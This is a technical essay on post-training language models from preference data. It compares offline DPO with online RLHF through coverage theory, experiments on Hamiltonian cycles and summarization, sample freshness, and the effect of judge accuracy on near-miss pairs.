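### Recognizing a Hamiltonian cycle without writing one

Another possible explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models is that they have to learn to write good outputs as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a graph once. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route.

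On 200 new graphs, the explicit models ranked the valid route higher in 98.0 percent of pairs, and the implicit models did so in 99.3 percent. But when the implicit models wrote a route for each graph, none of the routes was valid, even for graphs in the training data.

This combination is possible because the implicit reward measures relative change. The team proves that a policy can give every correct output an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct output grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that chance starts at one in a million and δ equals β, it need not exceed about three in a million. A policy trained on fixed pairs can therefore learn to rank a correct program above a faulty one and still almost never write the correct one.

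The experiment is weaker evidence about near misses than its accuracy suggests. The paper describes the rejected routes only as orderings of the points that don't form a valid cycle, without explaining how the team chose them. If they were random orderings, most were far from valid. Each graph has about 17 of the 45 possible links, so a random route of ten links would have about six missing links, and fewer than 1 percent of such routes would have only one or two. A model could then score well by roughly estimating how many links are missing. Swapping two neighboring points in a valid route usually leaves only one or two missing links, so pairs made this way would be a much stricter test.

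## Learning from fresh samples, and how to choose between the two

Online training replaces the fixed set of pairs with outputs the policy has just generated. Whether that is better depends on what the fixed data lack and how accurately the new outputs can be judged.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the training data represent what a good policy would produce. A common measure is the largest ratio between two probabilities,

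C = max over outputs y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where π is the target policy and μ is the distribution that the data came from. A lower C means better coverage. Suppose a good program has probability 0.5 under the target policy and one in a million in the data. Its ratio is 0.5/0.000001 = 500,000. Even 60,000 samples for that prompt would have only a 6 percent chance of including the program.

The ratio also shows how much a scoring error can grow. Suppose a reward model's score is off by 1 on this program and right on every other output. Its average squared error is one millionth on the data and 0.5 under the target policy. A test on held-out data from the same source would almost certainly miss the problem.

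Similar text doesn't lower the ratio. Even if the data contained the faulty price loop thousands of times, the ratio for the correct loop would still be 500,000. Generalization can help, though. Kim and colleagues define coverage by how much each feature of the outputs varies under the target policy compared with the data. For example, one feature might record whether a loop reaches the last item. If half of the target's outputs have this feature but only one in a million in the data does, the variances are 0.25 and 0.000001, a ratio of 250,000. If a tenth of the data's outputs for a typical prompt have it, the variance in the data is 0.09 and the ratio is 2.8. Other programs can then supply the missing evidence, but only if the model represents the feature.

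### Why offline methods need more coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare offline methods such as DPO with online RLHF, which trains a reward model on the same fixed pairs and then uses it to score fresh samples. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning a limit on the ratio that holds for every policy, not just the target. If a policy may put all its probability on any one output, every possible output needs some minimum probability in the data. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the limit C would be at least that large.

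Their counterexample has three outputs, A, B and C, and the starting model never produces C. Suppose it produces A and B half the time each, and the best policy would produce A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. With β at 0.5, DPO might learn implicit rewards for A and B that are both 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the loss is the same as for the best policy. But the probabilities of A and B are both multiplied by exp(−0.2), which lowers them to 65.5 and 16.4 percent. In this simplest form of likelihood displacement, the other 18.1 percent goes to C, about which the data contain no information.

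Online RLHF prevents this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts generating C. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed 2R/β. The data then need to cover only the policies within that distance, a condition called partial coverage.

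Partial coverage protects a policy from drifting but doesn't help it find rare good outputs. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one output against another by at most exp(4), about 55, so a program that appeared once in a million samples would appear at most about 55 times in a million. The theorem also assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the data, but a model can meet that assumption and still score a rare near miss incorrectly.

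Song and colleagues tested the idea with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh, unlabeled samples, to offline DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so poor control of the policy's distance from the reference model appears to explain only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

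### Extrapolating past the correct answer

Offline training can also raise the probability of good outputs that are not in the data. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes both outputs in the data less likely and a better, unseen output more likely. This happens because the model's features place the three outputs along a line.

A cliff can turn this into a disadvantage. For example, four versions of the price loop might end at `len(prices) - 2`, `len(prices) - 1`, `len(prices)` and `len(prices) + 1`. The third is correct, and the fourth crashes because it tries to read past the end of the list. The data contain only a comparison of the first two, in which the second is preferred because it misses fewer items. If the policy starts by giving each version a 25 percent probability, represents the versions as equally spaced, and learns that each step adds 1 point of score, the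 probabilities become 3, 9, 24 and 64 percent. The policy has extrapolated past the correct version to the one that crashes. Sampling the fourth version and running it once would reveal the mistake.

Kim and colleagues' theory assumes that such corrections are available, since the labels in every new batch follow people's true preferences. In this setting, an offline learner's error falls no faster than √(C/n) with n pairs, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many pairs. Online DPO cuts the error by a constant factor in each round, so every tenfold reduction takes about the same number of additional batches. However, each batch must be larger than a threshold that grows with C, so poor coverage also increases the amount of data online training needs. They also designed a way to choose pairs before training that removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, so well-chosen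 data can provide some of the benefit of continual sampling.

### What coverage leaves unexplained

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested several explanations for the online advantage. They relabeled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which stood in for human judgment. They then trained a smaller preference model on these labels to judge fresh samples in the online runs, while the offline runs used the labeled pairs directly. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs. At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced better policies, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets.

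To test coverage, the team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, but training on the shuffled pairs hardly improved on ordinary offline training, except on data from Chat Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples need to match the current policy only roughly.

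This result is compatible with the theorem of Song and colleagues. If a tenth of the shuffled data came from policies like the final one, the ratio for that policy is at most about 10, so the data cover a good policy very well. But the theorem requires the data to cover every policy, and no amount of shuffled data can do that.

Better data didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. Offline training on pairs sampled from the finished online policy produced a model only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs in which at least one output came from the starting model worked much better. An offline policy apparently benefits most from comparisons close to what it already writes.

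The ability to rank outputs did not explain the gap either. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the fixed pairs correctly and online policies about half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among offline policies, ranking accuracy and answer quality were almost unrelated.

Coverage explained more in two other cases. When the policy learned only to imitate the better output of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. These models are far smaller than current ones, and Tang and colleagues leave open how the gap depends on the type of data.

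### The gap between generating and verifying

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the online advantage is puzzling, because the reward model learns people's preferences only from the fixed pairs, and its labels on fresh samples add no new human information. They prove that RLHF and offline training end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring functions and training finds the exact optimum.

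In practice they don't. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same loss, data and starting model for online and offline training. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. The win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than with offline DPO, whether they used all the preference data or only part of it. Online training also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO, with no new human labels. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain doesn't seem to come from having more samples.

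Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from limited data. Online training then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while offline training has to search all policies. As evidence that judging is simpler, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

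If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where online training gained about 1 point at most, and with ROUGE-L as the reward, where it gained nothing. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary. A judge that has the reference could output it as the summary, so judging is no easier than writing.

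Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. With ROUGE-L, a learned reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, and fresh samples with inaccurate scores would be of little use under any theory.

Razin and colleagues raise a more direct objection. Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed that a policy can rank correct outputs above incorrect ones without being able to write correct ones, so the difficulty of writing can't by itself explain why DPO policies rank less accurately than ordinary reward models. Online training can still have a role, because a policy that ranks well but writes badly still needs a way to use its ranking ability to improve its writing.

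### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues found that samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as current ones in their mathematics runs. They also ran the comparison on ordinary chat requests, with a fixed reward model as the judge. In the table, GPT-4o judges the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
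| Before this training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples helped with both kinds of judge, and on AlpacaEval they helped more with the learned one. But that judge gave long answers higher rewards, and the policy's answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing the version of the policy with the highest reward after correcting for length. Training on chat alone also made the policy worse at mathematics, lowering its Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks together, with an exact checker for the mathematics, gave a score of 57.3.

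There are few close replications from 2026, and the related results are mixed. Kim and colleagues report that online DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving over successive rounds. In *CroCo*, offline DPO did better.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for web research entirely offline. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard searches in Chinese, compared with 25.5 for a 32-billion-parameter agent trained partly online. When compared with WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size, each agent won three of six benchmarks. The agents learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Most of the offline agent's ability came from imitating 33,000 successful searches, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The agent generated the searches in the DPO pairs itself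 after the imitation stage, so they are close to a single round of online data.

Cost was the main reason for training offline. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO took 20 to 30 minutes each and cost about $350 in search fees. Running a short program costs almost nothing by comparison.

### Correcting the policy where it fails

A fresh sample can also show where the policy goes wrong. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* uses this to teach models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using no commas. The policy writes an answer, and an editor finds the first place where the answer breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The policy continues from the corrected text, and this repeats until the answer complies. The replacements average fewer than two tokens. Training raises the probability of only those tokens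 and applies a KL penalty to the text between them.

The offline version collects edits once, from the starting model's answers, while the online version keeps collecting them from the current policy. The table shows results in percent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test | Before | Imitating whole edited answers | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions used in training | 13 | 40 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
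| The same instructions, new kinds of prompt | 21 | 57 | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| New instructions | 2 | 5 | 30 | 68 | 34 |
| Olympiad problems, no instruction | 61 | 61 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

The imitation runs and the offline edit runs used the same edited answers and differed only in which tokens the model learned from. That difference raised compliance from 40 to 87 percent, which is the clearest evidence here that identifying the decisive token matters.

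Online editing did best on the training instructions but much worse than offline editing on new ones. The paper suggests that once the policy had fixed its common failures, the online edits concentrated on the few left on the six types of training instruction. The offline edits still covered the starting model's whole range of failures.

A single comma can break an instruction, so a small edit can change compliance sharply, but a script can easily find the comma. Finding the wrong operator in a program is harder. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model to draft an answer, check it against a requirement and revise it. The model had more trouble detecting failures than fixing them. It noticed the problem in only 18 percent of the 631 drafts that broke the requirement, and 62 percent of the revisions it then made succeeded.

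### What sharpness adds

According to *Large Language Model Post-Training*, online preference training can expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons hide. Near misses are a likely source of these failures. As a policy improves, a larger share of its bad outputs should be nearly right, and fresh samples contain the mistakes it still makes.

Suppose a policy writes the correct price loop 60 percent of the time and the faulty one 40 percent. Two fresh samples then include one of each 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so about 480 of every 1,000 pairs are near-miss pairs. Suppose also that a fixed dataset has only 10 such pairs in 1,000. The table shows the number of right labels minus the number of wrong labels on these near-miss pairs.

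| Judge | Fixed data | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, always right | 10 | 480 |
| People, right 95 percent of the time | 9 | 432 |
| Reward model, right 55 percent of the time | 1 | 48 |
| Reward model, right 45 percent of the time | −1 | −48 |

Fresh sampling increases the judge's effect on training, whether that effect is good or bad. Ten pairs carefully labeled by people are better than 480 labeled by a reward model that slightly favors the faulty loop. People could label the fresh pairs too, but rarely fast enough for a long training run.

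The errors in the example are random. A real reward model tends to make the same error whenever the same edit appears, so at 55 percent accuracy it could train the policy correctly on some distinctions and backward on others. Its accuracy can also fall during training. Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference model became less accurate on the online policy's samples as that policy moved away from the original data.

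How developers pair the samples also matters. Swamy and colleagues paired the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one, as did Lanchantin and colleagues in their chat experiments. If a reward model gives the correct and the faulty loop nearly the same score, this method seldom pairs them, even when the fresh samples contain both. Developers with an exact checker can avoid this problem by pairing a random success with a random failure.

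Methods for handling wrong labels can cause a similar problem. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that can treat some pairs as mislabeled, which in effect limits how hard any one pair can push the policy. If the limit is 0.2 and the policy ranks a pair backward by 3 points, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.2. This helps when the label is wrong, but the algorithm can't distinguish a labeling error from a correctly labeled near miss that the policy ranks backward, so it reduces the push from both.

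Chen and colleagues also recommend pessimism with fixed data and optimism with fresh data. Pessimism lowers the value of outputs that are rare in the data, while optimism encourages the policy to try them. Pessimism also lowers the value of rare correct programs, because the method can't distinguish them from rare bad ones. Optimism is safer when a checker can reject the bad programs.

### Choosing between four cases

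No study has trained policies on tasks that differ only in how sharply quality changes. The recommendations below therefore combine measured results with inference.

| Judge and data | What favors this choice | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, fresh samples | The policy sometimes succeeds, and checking is cheap | Fresh samples beat fixed ones on mathematics | The advantage grows when most failures are near misses |
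| Exact checker, fixed data | The policy almost never succeeds, or each sample is expensive | Offline agents can compete with some online ones | Edited and checked near misses make up for some of the missing samples |
| Learned reward model, fresh samples | Quality changes gradually, or the reward model judges the policy's own near misses well | Fresh samples beat fixed ones on chat and summaries | The advantage shrinks or reverses if the reward model misses decisive edits |
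| Learned reward model, fixed data | The reward model is easy to exploit, and people can check its labels | Offline DPO did better in *CroCo* | A few expert near-miss pairs can be worth more than many fresh ones |

When small edits change quality sharply, the best case is to have an exact checker score fresh samples. The checker can clearly tell a near miss from a correct answer, even when the edit that separates them is hard for a learned judge to assess, and fresh samples keep training focused on the policy's current mistakes. This method fails when success is so rare that almost every reward is zero. It also has trouble when samples vary too little, because a policy that always writes the same loop gives the checker no different attempts to compare. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the policy's choice of next token became much more predictable in every version of online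 training.

When the policy rarely succeeds, fixed data can supply correct outputs that it never writes. A developer can take correct programs, change one token at a time, run the results and keep the pairs in which the edit causes a failure. The labels are as reliable as the tests. But the policy may not make these errors itself, and training on such similar outputs with DPO carries a high risk of displacement. Editing the policy's own failed programs would address the first problem, and training only on the edited tokens would address the second. Researchers have tested this combination on reasoning instructions, but not on program correctness.

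Both options are imperfect for jokes and poems. The results for chat favor fresh samples, but a good chat answer usually stays good when a word changes. In Lange's thesis on humor, online training with a learned reward model didn't measurably improve the results. This is consistent with the reward model missing decisive words, although the thesis didn't compare online and offline training on the same pairs. Before sampling at scale, a developer could have people judge a few hundred near-miss pairs from the current policy and compare the reward model's choices with theirs. If the reward model matches their choices little more often than chance, the human labels are more useful as training data than the reward model's scores.

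The two kinds of data also work in sequence. Swamy and colleagues found that online training after offline DPO brought further improvement. For a hard programming task, training on fixed examples could first make correct programs common enough to sample, and training on fresh samples with tests could then correct the remaining mistakes. If the policy succeeds 5 percent of the time, a group of 16 samples has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one correct program.
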